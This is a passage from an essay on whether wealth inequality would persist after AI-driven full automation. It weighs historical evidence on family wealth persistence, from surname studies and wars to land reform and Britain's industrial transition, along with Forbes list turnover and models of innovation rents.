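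In another of his scenarios, the rich fill the galaxy with their descendants, who are all equally wealthy, while poor people stay on Earth. Measured inequality would be very low. If 8 billion people had nothing and 8 trillion descendants shared everything equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.001, although the people on Earth would be no better off. So a low coefficient in a growing population is weak evidence that the poor have gained anything.

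The largest gaps might be between generations. Alexander imagines that investments grow a thousandfold in the first year of an AI boom and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests $25,000 of it would have $25 million a year later. If returns then fell to 10 percent, a person born later would have to save $25,000 a year for about 48 years to reach the same amount. By then, the older person's money would have grown another hundredfold.

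No model in the previous sections predicts a thousandfold return, but the effect doesn't require one. At a return of 18 percent a year, a dollar invested 30 years before someone's birth is worth $143 when they are born. If this objection is right, a small, permanent aristocracy is less likely, because anyone with savings at the right time could join the rich, but total inequality would be greater.

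Wealth might matter less because there would be little left to buy. Alexander suggests that once everyone has all the ordinary goods they want, the rich might have more only of prestige goods, such as old artefacts or land on Earth. He adds that people might live in virtual worlds, where anyone could be the richest person. thezvi makes a similar point about absolute living standards, saying he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

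This is the most persuasive objection for anyone who cares mainly about comfort, but it is weaker for goods that remain scarce. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on the best beaches, someone a thousand times richer gets a thousand times as much beach. Virtual worlds also need computers and energy, so their residents would depend on whoever owned those. thezvi accepts that people have good reason to fear extreme wealth, because its owners can turn it into political power. That concern remains even if the rich have nothing else to buy.

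### If machines, land or people are scarce

How fast the gaps widen depends on which factor stays scarce. If machines stay productive no matter how many there are, returns stay high and saving can multiply a fortune without limit. With a 30 percent return, the ratio of wealth between an owner who saves 90 percent of their returns and one who saves 60 percent doubles about every nine years. Anyone with some money can buy machines, so newcomers who save patiently can still build wealth, but people with no capital have nothing to invest.

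If land or another fixed resource limits production, landowners gain a windfall during the transition, and gaps then grow more slowly. In Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource, capital ends up earning about 4 percent after depreciation. If that return held, the same two owners would take about 60 years to reach a ratio of two to one. Someone who bought land after its price had risen would earn only an ordinary return, so newcomers could not easily repeat the early owners' gain. Patient families could still buy out impatient ones. But because land doesn't wear out, a family that never sold its land or divided it among heirs would keep its share.

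Human presence would have the opposite effect, because everyone is born with some of it and it is the one scarce factor that nobody can accumulate or inherit. With equal wages and a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth, the coefficient for income would be 0.75 if there were no labour income, but 0.53 if customers' preference for people kept labour's share of income at 30 percent. It would be higher than 0.53 if a few stars earned most of the wages.

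Wages would also bring back the dilution that Christiano described. If labour received 30 percent of income, capital grew by 5 percent a year and everyone saved the same fraction of their income, a rich owner's share of all capital would halve about every 48 years. To hold that share steady, the owner's saving rate would have to be about 43 percent higher than the average person's.

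## Whether family wealth and status survive upheaval

Nobody can yet test the prediction that wealth shares will freeze after full automation. But economists have followed families through wars, revolutions and windfalls to see how long an advantage lasts. Much of this research is about occupation and schooling, because old records of wealth are rare.

### Measuring persistence

Researchers usually measure how far family wealth and status persist by the correlation between parents and children. It is 0 if a parent's position doesn't help predict the child's, and 1 if children end up in exactly their parents' relative positions. If wealth inequality is the same in both generations, the correlation is also the fraction of a wealth advantage, measured in logarithms, that families keep on average. Suppose a family starts with ten times the typical wealth and keeps the same fraction of its advantage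 in every generation.

| Generations later | Family's wealth if the correlation is 0.4 | Family's wealth if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times typical | 6.3 times typical |
| 2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.3 |

If the correlation between parents' and children's wealth is 0.4, a rich family's great-grandchildren have nearly average wealth, but if it is 0.8, the family is still twice as rich as others after about 150 years.

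The most direct way to estimate the correlation is to link parents' and children's records, for example by finding a man in one census and his sons in a later one. For earlier centuries, researchers often lack these links and use surnames instead. If people with a rare surname earned twice the average in one generation and 1.7 times the average in the next, about 77 percent of the advantage persisted, measured in logarithms. A third method uses family trees to compare cousins as well as parents and children.

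### Clark's studies of England

The economic historian Gregory Clark has made the strongest case that status persists for centuries. *Social mobility in the UK, as revealed by research on surnames* (Clark, 2022) explains that England suits his method because most people had surnames by 1300 and erratic spelling created many rare ones. His surname studies often estimate persistence at 0.7 to 0.8 per generation, far above most estimates that compare parents with their children.

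Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, later found a similar figure without relying on surname averages. He used a family tree of 422,374 people with rarer surnames, born in England between 1600 and 2022. For men born from 1780 to 1859, the correlation in occupational status was 0.58 between brothers, 0.43 between first cousins, 0.27 between second cousins and 0.07 between fourth cousins. Each step outward in the family tree multiplied the correlation by about 0.79. He found roughly the same rate for literacy, higher education and house values, and for people born before and after the spread of public schooling. The rate for wealth at death was higher, at 0.84 for people born from 1780 to 1859 and 0.86 for those born from 1860 to 1919.

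Clark argues that this pattern looks like genetic inheritance combined with marriage between similar people. If m is the correlation between spouses in whatever they pass on, each step in the family tree preserves a fraction (1 + m)/2. If people married at random, m would be 0 and half would survive each step. A fraction of 0.79 requires m to be about 0.57. Clark accepts that his data can't prove genes are the cause.

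In *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data and found that families pass on money in much the same pattern as genes. Among men born from 1780 to 1859, the correlation between a man's occupational status and his father's wealth was 0.72. The formula works equally well if m measures how closely spouses match in inherited money, so we can't tell from Clark's rate of 0.79 whether rich families kept their position through ability or through their assets. In *Hereditarian Fallacies?*, his reply to these critics, Clark describes the pattern as consistent with genetic inheritance, which is weaker than claiming that genes explain it.

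Benning and colleagues also dispute that mobility stayed constant. They found that correlations between parents and children generally fell over time. In Clark's own figures, the correlation for higher education fell from 0.54 to 0.37 between his two groups of births. But this is compatible with a constant rate of 0.79, because parents may have passed on less of their status to begin with, while what they did pass on faded as slowly as before.

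The rate at which status faded is less certain than Clark's narrow range implies. The correlation for fourth cousins born from 1780 to 1859 is based on 17,382 pairs, but these include only 1,878 different people. When Benning and colleagues used only one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins were much higher. This result gives no reason to think that status faded faster than Clark estimated.

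### Why surnames give higher figures

Surname-based estimates of mobility can differ greatly even when they use the same people. In *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026) compared the occupations of American men in the 1940 census with those of the previous generation in 1920, scoring each occupation by its typical income.

| What they compared with the son's score | Estimate |
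|---|---|
| His father's score | 0.39 |
| The average for his surname in the full 1920 census | 0.59 |
| The average for his surname in a separate 5 percent sample | 0.29 |

The last figure is low because a small sample gives noisy averages and usually leaves out the man's own father. In *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) found in Finnish and American records that name-based results depend on how often the sample includes the men's own fathers.

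Clark explains the higher figure by arguing that one person's income is a noisy sign of family status, and that averaging by surname removes the noise. His critics reply that surnames also indicate race and region, which change slowly between generations. In the American data, race and location were among the most persistent traits that surnames captured. A high surname estimate may therefore mean that groups stay unequal, even if families within each group change rank fairly often.

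Del Pizzo and colleagues argue that both explanations are partly right, because families pass on different things at different rates. Suppose half of the variation in income comes from traits that parents pass on at a rate of 0.8, and the other half from luck, which they don't pass on. A son's income then has a correlation of 0.4 with his father's, 0.32 with his grandfather's and 0.26 with his great-grandfather's. If families lost 60 percent of their advantage each generation, the last two figures would be 0.16 and 0.06.

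Linked family records support this slower decline. In Clark's data on modern house values, the correlation is 0.36 between parent and child and 0.28 between grandparent and grandchild, more than twice the 0.13 expected from multiplying 0.36 by itself. A Swedish study described by Del Pizzo and colleagues added aunts, uncles and cousins, and found that figures for parents and children alone understate long-run persistence by at least a third. The critics are right that 0.8 poorly describes a typical parent and child, but the advantages that survive the first generation seem to fade slowly.

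### Florence after six centuries

In the longest comparison, *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, Barone and Mocetti (2021) used surnames to match Florence's taxpayers in 1427 with people living there in 2011. They estimate an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, so a family whose ancestors earned ten times more than another's in 1427 would now earn about 10 percent more.

VoxEU's *What's your (sur)name?*, the researchers' own summary, compares families at the 90th and 10th percentiles of earnings in 1427. Descendants of the richer families earn about 5 percent more today, and a similar comparison for property wealth shows a gap of more than 10 percent. People are also more likely to be lawyers, bankers, doctors, pharmacists or goldsmiths if families with their surname were concentrated in the same profession in 1427.

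These gaps are small, but it is surprising that any remain. If a generation lasts 30 years, about 20 generations separate the two dates. A correlation of 0.4 between parents and children would shrink to almost zero over that time, and even 0.8 would shrink to 0.01. For 0.04 to remain, families would have to keep about 85 percent of their advantage each generation. Barone and Mocetti suggest that there was very little mobility before industrialisation, and much of the decline may therefore be recent.

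The result covers only surnames that survived in Florence. The true figure could differ if descendants who left the city did much better or worse than those who stayed, although the researchers report that the result holds when they correct for selective matching. A shared surname also makes descent probable but not certain.

### Slaveholding families after the Civil War

The American Civil War gives better evidence than long-run averages of what happens to a family that suddenly loses its fortune, because emancipation ended slaveholders' legal ownership of people. Enslaved people had accounted for $3.1 billion of the roughly $8.1 billion of wealth that Southerners reported in 1860.

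Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, used the census to follow white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. By 1870, those with more slaves had lost substantially more wealth. But their sons had almost caught up with those of the comparison families by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. In an earlier version of the paper, Ager and colleagues reported that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation.

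The recovery was in status, and perhaps not in wealth. The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so later comparisons rely on measures such as occupation and schooling. The comparison families were rich too, and had lived through the same war. The study therefore measures the effect of losing more than other rich families did, not whether Southern planters as a class kept their position.

Ager and colleagues think that marriage and contacts with other elite families may have helped slaveholding families recover. Sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other former slaveholding families. The researchers found less evidence that inherited skills or a talent for business explained the recovery.

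*Slaveholder ancestry and current net worth* found that members of the US Congress whose ancestors held 16 or more slaves are about five times as rich as members whose ancestors held none. The gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, race, ethnicity and education. But members of Congress are a small and unusual group, and the comparison can't show whether their money came from their ancestors.

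People freed by emancipation had no such networks. According to research by Bruce Sacerdote, their descendants took roughly two generations to catch up in education and skills with the descendants of Black Americans who were free before emancipation.

### Chinese elites after the revolution

Land reform in China around 1950 took land from landlords and rich peasants, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 closed most of the usual routes through schools and universities. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines archival records with modern census and survey data to compare the grandchildren of the old elite with other people's.

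In the short run, the revolutions made the two groups much more equal. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 percent more than others and have about 11 percent more years of schooling. That gap is presumably far smaller than the one between a landlord and a tenant before the revolution, so the families regained only part of their old advantage.

These families had lost their land, so inherited property is unlikely to explain their descendants' later success. Alesina and colleagues find evidence that parents passed on knowledge and values, and that family networks survived. NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* gives the example of Guangyu Huang, whose grandfather was a rich landlord and whose father received no inheritance or formal education. Huang collected rubbish as a child, won a place at a prestigious university and founded the retailer GOME Electronics, which made him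 one of the richest men in China.

### Free land in Georgia

The state of Georgia carried out almost the reverse experiment in 1832, when it evicted the Cherokee and gave away their land by lottery. About 98 percent of eligible men registered. Officials drew names from one drum and slips from another, and 18,309 of the slips gave the location of a 160-acre parcel. Winners could sell their claim at once and never had to visit the land.

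In *Shocking Behavior*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2015) used the 1850 census to find 14,306 white men who had been eligible for the draw, and matched each of 1,758 of them to a single name on the published list of winners. Winners and losers had been similar before the draw. By 1850, winners were about $748 richer than losers, equal to five years' pay for an unskilled labourer.

The winners' children gained almost nothing that the researchers could detect. They were no more likely to attend school than the losers' children. As adults, the sons were no more literate, had no better occupations and were not measurably richer in 1860 or 1870. The winners' grandchildren were no more likely to be literate or to attend school. Yet in the same group of families, richer fathers generally had richer and better-educated sons. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that much of this link comes from something other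 than money, such as abilities or habits that run in families.

The evidence on schooling is stronger than the evidence on inherited wealth. If a winner had divided the extra money equally, each son would have received only about $140. The data can't firmly rule out a difference of that size in 1870, but they do rule out the larger difference expected if the money had earned much more than 3 percent a year in the meantime.

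The prize was also too small to support a family. At a 5 percent return, $748 would bring in $37 a year, when a labourer earned about $148. A fortune large enough to live on might have lasted longer. Bleakley and Ferrie found in *Up from Poverty?* that winning mostly moved men from the middle of the wealth distribution towards the top and left the bottom largely unchanged.

### Money, skills, connections and marriage

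The Georgia winners gained money but no new skills or family connections, and their descendants kept little or none of the advantage. The descendants of the Chinese and Southern elites recovered after those families lost their money but kept their connections and much of their knowledge. These cases suggest that, when most people live by working, a moderate amount of money does less for a family's position than its skills and connections do.

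Money still matters. Del Pizzo and colleagues cite studies in Sweden, Denmark and the United States in which grandparents' wealth predicts grandchildren's wealth even among people whose parents are equally rich. The advantage appears well before most people inherit, so it can't come only from bequests that skip a generation. Grandparents might also pay for a house or a degree, or make it safer to start a business.

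Swedish military records give some idea of how much skills matter. On average, about 18 percent of the difference in fathers' earnings carried over to their sons. Of the part linked to fathers' non-cognitive skills, as the army measured them, 48 percent carried over. This doesn't prove that the skills caused the sons' success, since fathers who scored well may have differed in other ways too.

Connections are hard to separate from skills. A Florentine lawyer's child may learn to argue at home, but may also get a first job more easily through the family's contacts. Barone and Mocetti's evidence on professions fits either explanation. The Civil War study points more clearly to connections, because skills seemed less important there.

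Marriage between advantaged families can preserve their advantage, whatever its source. Suppose someone with $10 million marries someone equally rich, and they leave everything to two children. Each child gets $10 million. If the spouse has nothing, each child gets $5 million, and after three generations of such marriages each descendant has $1.25 million.

Spouses also seem to match more closely than ordinary data suggest. Del Pizzo and colleagues describe estimates for England of a correlation of about 0.8 between spouses' underlying occupational status, compared with a measured correlation of 0.39. In Sweden, similarity between relatives falls by only around a quarter with each extra link by marriage.

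### If human work loses its value

Emancipation, the Chinese revolutions and the Georgia lottery were political events that changed who owned property while people could still earn a living. Huang, for example, could turn a university place into a career and then a fortune. None of these studies observed a technological shock like full automation, which would leave property with its current owners and take away the value of most work.

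Clark's English data span a technological transition, and Clark, Cummins and Curtis also found in *Measuring Mobility* (2022) that occupational persistence changed little between 1837 and 2021. But skilled work stayed valuable throughout the Industrial Revolution. We also can't tell from a steady average whether landowners or industrialists held the largest fortunes.

If machines can do a lawyer's or founder's job better and more cheaply, a family that has lost its income can no longer recover it by passing on those skills. An heir who is patient or good at judging risk may still keep more of a fortune, though a capable AI adviser would reduce that advantage. Families might also benefit from passing on whatever makes customers prefer a particular human performer or therapist, if such work still pays well.

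Connections would probably hold their value better than skills, because they could still bring things that money alone doesn't buy, such as early entry into a private investment or a government's favour. But a family that had lost everything would have little to invest, even if friends offered it a good opportunity. Marrying into a family that had kept its assets would then be one of the few ways to regain wealth, and rich families might have more reason to avoid such marriages.

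Even small inheritances would matter more if people had no wages. In Georgia, a son's $140 would have earned $7 a year at 5 percent, about a twentieth of a labourer's pay, so it made little difference whether his father had won. Without wages, that $7 would be his whole private income, and a neighbour who inherited nothing would have none. If the son could live on public support and reinvest everything at 18 percent a year, his $140 would grow to about $20,000 in 30 years, while the neighbour would still have nothing to invest.

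The past recoveries are therefore weak evidence that families in an automated economy could rebuild after losing their property. Families recovered largely through resources that a government could not easily confiscate, but most of those resources were valuable because human work was valuable. In an automated economy, a confiscation on the scale of China's might do more lasting damage to a family's position than it did in the twentieth century, while a family that kept its property would depend much less on having capable children.

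## What earlier technological transitions did to old fortunes

New technology can shrink a fortune by making the owner's assets less scarce, even if the owner keeps all of them. If AI did this to the rich of 2026, their wealth might not last as long as the models of full automation imply. Industrialisation is the best-known case of new technology supposedly shrinking old fortunes, but Britain's great landowners stayed richer than the factory owners for longer than the usual story suggests, and many of the landowners profited from industry.

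### Landed and industrial wealth in Britain

The historian William Rubinstein studied the British rich through probate records, the documents that executors needed to carry out a will. He listed everyone who died between 1809 and 1839 and left at least £100,000 in personal assets, worth £8 to £10 million in 2009 money. Big industrial fortunes are very rare among the 881 names, according to a review in the London Review of Books. Most new money came from overseas trade, shipping, finance, law, medicine and luxury goods. London accounted for two thirds of the wealth, and Manchester, the centre of the cotton industry, was poor by comparison.

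These records leave out land, so they understate how rich the aristocracy was. The Duke of Sutherland, who died in 1833, left a million pounds but also owned one and a half million acres, so he was at least seven times as rich as his probate record suggests. The records also lag behind events, because a merchant who died at 75 in 1830 had probably made most of his money before 1810. Industrial fortunes became much more common in Victorian times, but Rubinstein argued that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until 1914 or later (cited in Scott 2021, *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*).

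One reason is that industry needed things that landowners had. Mining companies paid landowners a royalty for access to coal and bore the cost of sinking the shafts. The royalty worked like Ricardo's rent on a good field, because the cheaper a seam was to mine, the more its owner could charge. Some owners developed the minerals themselves. In the second half of the nineteenth century, Rowland Winn restored his family's finances by exploiting the minerals under its estates, including ironstone in Lincolnshire.

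The growth of towns similarly raised the value of building land. The Dukes of Westminster and Bedford owned large parts of central London, where growing trade and population pushed up rents. Industrialisation made the land that such families already owned scarcer relative to demand.

Lindert (1986), in *Unequal English Wealth since 1670*, compared social classes using probate records from four regions, adjusted to represent the whole population. Between 1740 and 1873, merchants and people with landed titles accumulated personal wealth much faster than everyone else. Shopkeepers, craftsmen and farmers more than doubled their average personal wealth but still fell behind. The average personal wealth of the richest 1 percent rose from 32 times that of the bottom 95 percent in 1740 to 106 times in 1875.

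### Sixty years of slow wage growth

Early in the Industrial Revolution, workers gained much less than the owners of capital. In Britain, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent (Allen 2009, *Engels' pause*). Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per worker | Yearly growth in real wages |
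|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Labour's share of income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. Capital's share more than doubled by mid-century, from 20 percent to over 40 percent, so land's share fell from about 20 percent to less than 10 percent. Rent per acre was still rising slowly, but the rest of the economy grew faster. Allen counts income from housing as profit, so the falling share applies to farmland, and the great urban landlords may have done better.

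Allen explains the pause with a model in which output depends on land, capital and labour, and inventions have the same effect as adding workers. If a decade's inventions are equivalent to 20 percent more workers, and nobody builds more machines, capital becomes scarcer relative to labour and earns more. Allen estimates that the return on capital rose from near 10 percent a year to over 20 percent. In his model, savings come out of profits and rents, so higher profits paid for new machines. Wages began to keep up with output once there was enough capital to go with the new technology.

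Others attribute the pause to bad luck and policy. Bad harvests and war with France raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Clark, whose surname studies the previous section described, disputes that there was a pause. He estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly than Allen believes, which would make workers the main winners. Allen rejects both of Clark's data series and argues that his model reproduces the pause and the recovery without the Corn Laws. So bad luck and policy weren't necessary to produce the pause, but they could still have made it worse.

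New machines raised wages in Victorian Britain because each one still needed workers, as in Korinek and Suh's model before machines can do every task. The recovery in wages therefore gives little reason to expect the same under full automation. The British case is better evidence of how long a transition can take, since someone who started work in 1800 could have retired before wages rose much.

### How steamships made English farmland less scarce

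The supply of farmland in England was fixed, but its owners lost much of their advantage when steamships and railways gave British consumers access to American and Canadian fields. Britain imported about 1.4 million quarters of wheat in 1846, the year it repealed the Corn Laws, and 9 million in 1871. Over the same 25 years, wheat became about 15 percent cheaper relative to products such as meat and milk. Its relative price fell another 26 percent by 1901, when 95 percent of Britain's imported wheat came from the New World.

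Landowners were particularly exposed to falling prices because rent is what remains of a farm's revenue after the farmer's other costs. If an acre produces £8 worth of wheat and costs £6 to farm, the owner can charge £2. If the price of wheat falls by 15 percent, only £0.80 remains, so the rent falls by 60 percent unless the farmer can cut costs or switch to something else. Many farmers did switch, and between 1871 and 1901 the area under grain fell by 29 percent while permanent pasture grew by 35 percent. The average rent per acre fell by about 29 percent between 1877 and 1901.

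The losses depended on where the land was. *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* (Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg, 2024) compares over 10,000 parishes in England and Wales. Before the imports arrived, parishes with good wheat land had followed the same trends as the others. By 1901, they had lost 18 percent of their population and 24 percent of their property value relative to parishes less suited to wheat. In a simulation of the fall in grain prices alone, rents dropped by 10 percent in the best wheat areas and rose by 10 percent in the worst.

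Rents rose in the west because it was better suited to grazing and because workers moved there from the wheat counties. Landowners in the east couldn't move their land, but a family with estates in both regions would have lost less, and one that also owned coal or part of a city could have gained overall. Politics also caused part of the loss, since imported grain would have been more expensive if Britain had kept the Corn Laws.

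### From dukes to shipowners

By the late 1920s, business had clearly overtaken land as a source of the highest incomes. Scott studied a tax office list of 438 people whose incomes in 1928/9 exceeded £50,000, roughly what a fortune of £1 million would earn. The shipowner Sir John Ellerman, whose father was an immigrant corn broker who had left £600, came first with £1,553,000. Baron Ashton, who had pioneered the mass production of linoleum, came second with £760,000. The Dukes of Bedford and Westminster were only seventh and eighth, with £360,000 and £336,000. A few years later, only 8.2 percent of people with incomes above £50,000 relied mainly on landed estates.

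Technology was only part of the reason. Scott found that the business fortunes came mostly from a narrow range of industries in which companies had merged or formed cartels and newcomers faced high barriers. He concludes that the list reflects restricted competition more than each industry's importance to the country. The First World War also destroyed 57 percent of the elite's wealth, by one estimate Scott cites, and hit landed families especially hard. Many of them sold land between 1919 and 1921 or later, after its price had fallen a long way.

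Few of the 295 prominent businessmen studied in *Businessmen and land ownership in the late nineteenth century* (Nicholas, 2003) owned land on a large scale, and those who did kept only a small part of their wealth in it. Businessmen therefore did not simply replace the old families on their estates. Some business money reached the aristocracy through marriage instead. For example, the banker Thomas Coutts left most of his fortune to his widow, who married an aristocrat, as did all three of his daughters.

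Many aristocrats fell down the wealth rankings without becoming poor. Those who lost out were mainly gentry and minor nobility, while the richest landed families had often begun buying other assets in the nineteenth century. Probate records of hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018 show no fall in their average wealth until after the First World War, and it then fell roughly in line with the wealth of other rich people. In every decade, the typical peer left more than £1 million in 2018 money.

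These figures leave out trusts and most of the land that peers owned, which families had legally tied up for their heirs, so they can't show how much families lost when farm rents fell. But if the fall had ruined families, their heirs would have had less income to save, and the personal fortunes that peers left should have dropped much sooner.

### Land's falling share and rising price

Farmland, the main asset of the old rich, became a much smaller part of the nation's wealth. Lindert estimates that land made up almost half of English households' net worth in the late 1600s. Its share fell to 18 percent by the 1870s and below 5 percent by the 1970s. If a family had always owned 1 percent of the land and nothing else, its share of all wealth would have fallen from about 0.5 percent to 0.18 percent by the 1870s and to less than 0.05 percent by the 1970s. The family might still have grown richer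 in absolute terms the whole time.

The decline in land's share of wealth held back inequality, because landownership was even more concentrated than other wealth. Between 1740 and 1875, the richest 5 percent of households' share of net worth stayed at about 74 percent, even though the gaps between classes were widening. Lindert calculates that it would have risen by about 6 percentage points if land and buildings had kept a constant share of wealth. But the richest 1 percent still increased their share from about 44 percent to 61 percent, at the expense of the next 4 percent. Lindert's data on debts are thin, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of change.

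Land became important again, though. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2014) collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices were mostly flat until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose steeply, to about three times their 1900 level. Australia had the largest long-run increase and Germany the smallest. The researchers separated the price of a house into the cost of rebuilding it and the value of the land underneath, and found that land accounts for about 80 percent of the increase between 1950 and 2012.

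Suppose a house costs $100,000, half of it for the land. If the price doubles while the cost of building stays the same, the land's value triples from $50,000 to $150,000. The owner gets this gain without building anything. Higher land prices can therefore raise a country's ratio of wealth to income without any increase in physical capital, which supports Raval's objection to the way Piketty measured capital.

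Residential land stayed cheap for a long time while populations and incomes grew. Cheaper transport is a likely reason, since railways, trams and cars let people live further from their work, which brought more land into use. Once that effect weakened, growing demand pushed up prices. Long-run house prices are hard to measure because houses have improved since 1870, when they had no electric light, and because some of the early data cover only one city. Knoll and colleagues argue that these problems don't explain the overall pattern.

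Ricardo expected growth to enrich landlords most, and Knoll and colleagues say their results recall his argument. But by the time land prices rose sharply, many more people owned some land. Fewer than a sixth of households in England and Wales owned their home in 1873, compared with about half by the 1980s. So most of the gain went to a much broader group than Ricardo's landlords, though renters got none of it.

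### What innovators keep

Landowners gained from other people's inventions, but innovators themselves keep only about 2 percent of what their innovations are worth to society, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Most of the rest goes to consumers through lower prices.

Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American business between 1948 and 2001. If companies kept most of the value of their innovations, profits should have risen a lot when productivity did. They rose only slightly. He estimated that innovators capture about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that competitors erode this by about 20 percent a year. The share that they keep over the whole life of an innovation is then

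0.07 × d/(d + 0.20)

where d is the rate at which we discount future benefits, minus the rate at which those benefits grow. If d is 9 percent, innovators keep 2.2 percent of the total value. If it is 4 percent, they keep 1.2 percent, because more of the value comes in the distant future, when others have copied the invention.

The 2 percent figure is an average, and the share varies widely between industries and companies. A company with a strong patent may keep far more, while many inventors lose money. The estimate also depends on separating the effect of innovation on profits from everything else that changes them. It doesn't include scarcity rents that go to people other than the innovator, such as the owner of a coal seam when steam engines spread.

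Even 2 percent of the value created by a very valuable technology can make its owners extremely rich. The valuations that OpenAI and Anthropic sought in November 2026 add up to $2.65 trillion. If those valuations were correct and the labs kept 2.2 percent of the value they created, AI would have to be worth about $120 trillion to society in total. Nordhaus's result is therefore compatible with enormous AI fortunes, but it suggests that they would come with much larger benefits for other people, as long as competitors can copy AI as quickly as they copied earlier inventions. If competitors can't, owners may keep a larger share of the value, as the millionaires of 1928 illustrate.

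### Why existing shareholders fall behind

Owners of old industries can lose from innovation even when the economy as a whole gains. Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman (2020) model this in *Left Behind*, where shareholders receive only part of the profit from new ideas and the people who have the ideas keep the rest. Nobody can invest in those ideas in advance, because people can't sell a share in ideas they haven't had yet.

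Suppose all existing companies are worth $100 billion and an investor owns 1 percent of each. New companies worth $30 billion then appear and take $10 billion of value from the old ones. The investor's shares are now worth $0.9 billion out of a total of $120 billion, or 0.75 percent. Buying shares in the new companies now doesn't help, because the investor has to pay the full price for them and the founders and their early backers have already made the gain.

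An index fund, which holds shares in every listed company, is therefore only a partial defence. It protects investors from betting on the wrong company, but it buys new companies only after they list. Shareholders can lose out even when the innovation happens inside a company they own, because key employees may demand much of the profit. Kogan and colleagues fit their model to American data on growth and share prices rather than following individual families, so their evidence about the size of the transfer is indirect.

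### Turnover among the richest Americans

*Forbes* magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982, so researchers can measure how often new people displace the old rich. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) found that only 34 people from the first list were still on the list in 2014. *Family, Education, and Sources of Wealth among the Richest Americans* (Kaplan and Rauh, 2013) found that the share of people on the list who were the first generation of their family to run the business rose from 40 percent in 1982 to 69 percent in 2011.

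Few of these founders grew up poor. The share of the list who grew up in wealthy families fell from 60 to 32 percent, but the share who grew up poor stayed at around 20 percent. Most of the change came from people whose parents had some money but weren't rich. A comfortable childhood and a good education were enough to get started, particularly in technology and finance, where one successful company can serve the whole world.

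New fortunes also increased inequality. *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) attributes about half of the rise in the top wealth share since the 1980s to differences in how fast individual fortunes grew, which let newcomers overtake people already at the top. High turnover therefore doesn't show that wealth is becoming more evenly spread.

A fortune can also drop off the list without shrinking. The minimum to get on it was $75 million in 1982 and $1.55 billion in 2014, so a fortune at the bottom of the first list had to grow by almost 10 percent a year to stay on. One that grew by 7 percent a year would have reached about $650 million, which was far below the 2014 minimum but more than three times its 1982 value after inflation. Death and inheritance also remove names. If someone with $4 billion had left it equally to four children in 2014, none of them would have qualified,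 although the family still had all the money.

The AI boom has so far enlarged old fortunes and created new ones. Edwin Chen joined the 2025 Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans with $18 billion from Surge AI, which he founded in 2020 to prepare training data for AI developers. He had taken no money from outside investors, so index funds had no share in the gain. Larry Ellison, who co-founded the software company Oracle in 1977, ranked second with $276 billion after profiting from demand for AI data centres. More newcomers are likely as AI labs go public. A founder who owns 1 percent of a company worth $1.4 trillion has $14 billion, well above the $3.8 billion minimum for the 2025 list.

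### If machines found the companies

Chen and Ellerman became rich because they had abilities that the existing rich could hire but not own. Trammell expects this kind of turnover to end when AI systems start the new companies. Whoever owns an AI system also owns the ideas it will produce later, so investors can buy a share of those ideas today by buying stock in a listed company that owns such a system. In the example with $100 billion of existing companies, the new businesses might then belong to the old companies from the start. The investor's stake would stay at 1 percent of the total, instead of falling to 0.75 percent, and would be worth $1.2 billion.

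Investors today can also diversify more easily than a Victorian landowner could. Many aristocratic estates had legal restrictions on sale, and a family that owned only wheat fields in the east of England had little protection against cheap American grain. A modern investor can quickly buy small stakes in thousands of companies. If chips are scarce for ten years and power plants for the next ten, someone who owns both can stay rich without predicting the change.

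These two differences make past turnover a poor guide to what would happen after full automation. The Forbes list changed so much partly because human founders kept taking a share of the new wealth, and because many of the people on it had most of their money in one company. Without these causes, a rich family could keep its share of wealth through several changes in what is scarce, provided it didn't spend too much or divide its money among many heirs.

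But neither condition is certain to hold. Most index funds leave out private companies and most land. The owners of an AI lab that stayed private, or a family that owned the best sites for solar power, could grow richer faster than investors who held every listed share. Some of the richest people in 2026 have most of their wealth in a single company, often because selling would mean losing control or paying a large tax bill. AI that can start a rival company in a week might destroy such a fortune faster than human competitors ever did. The rich list could then keep changing while diversified families further down kept their places.

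Newcomers would also find it harder to benefit from that kind of turnover. Ellerman, who overtook the dukes, inherited almost no money, but his own work was enough to get him into business. In an automated economy, a poor person with an excellent AI and a good idea would still need money for compute, and a richer person's AI might produce the same idea at the same time.

The transition itself is different because people still found companies while AI is improving. The British record suggests that new fortunes can appear quickly in such a period without ruining old ones, and that owners of land, ports or power may gain as much as inventors.

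## Whether property claims hold and what taxes could reach

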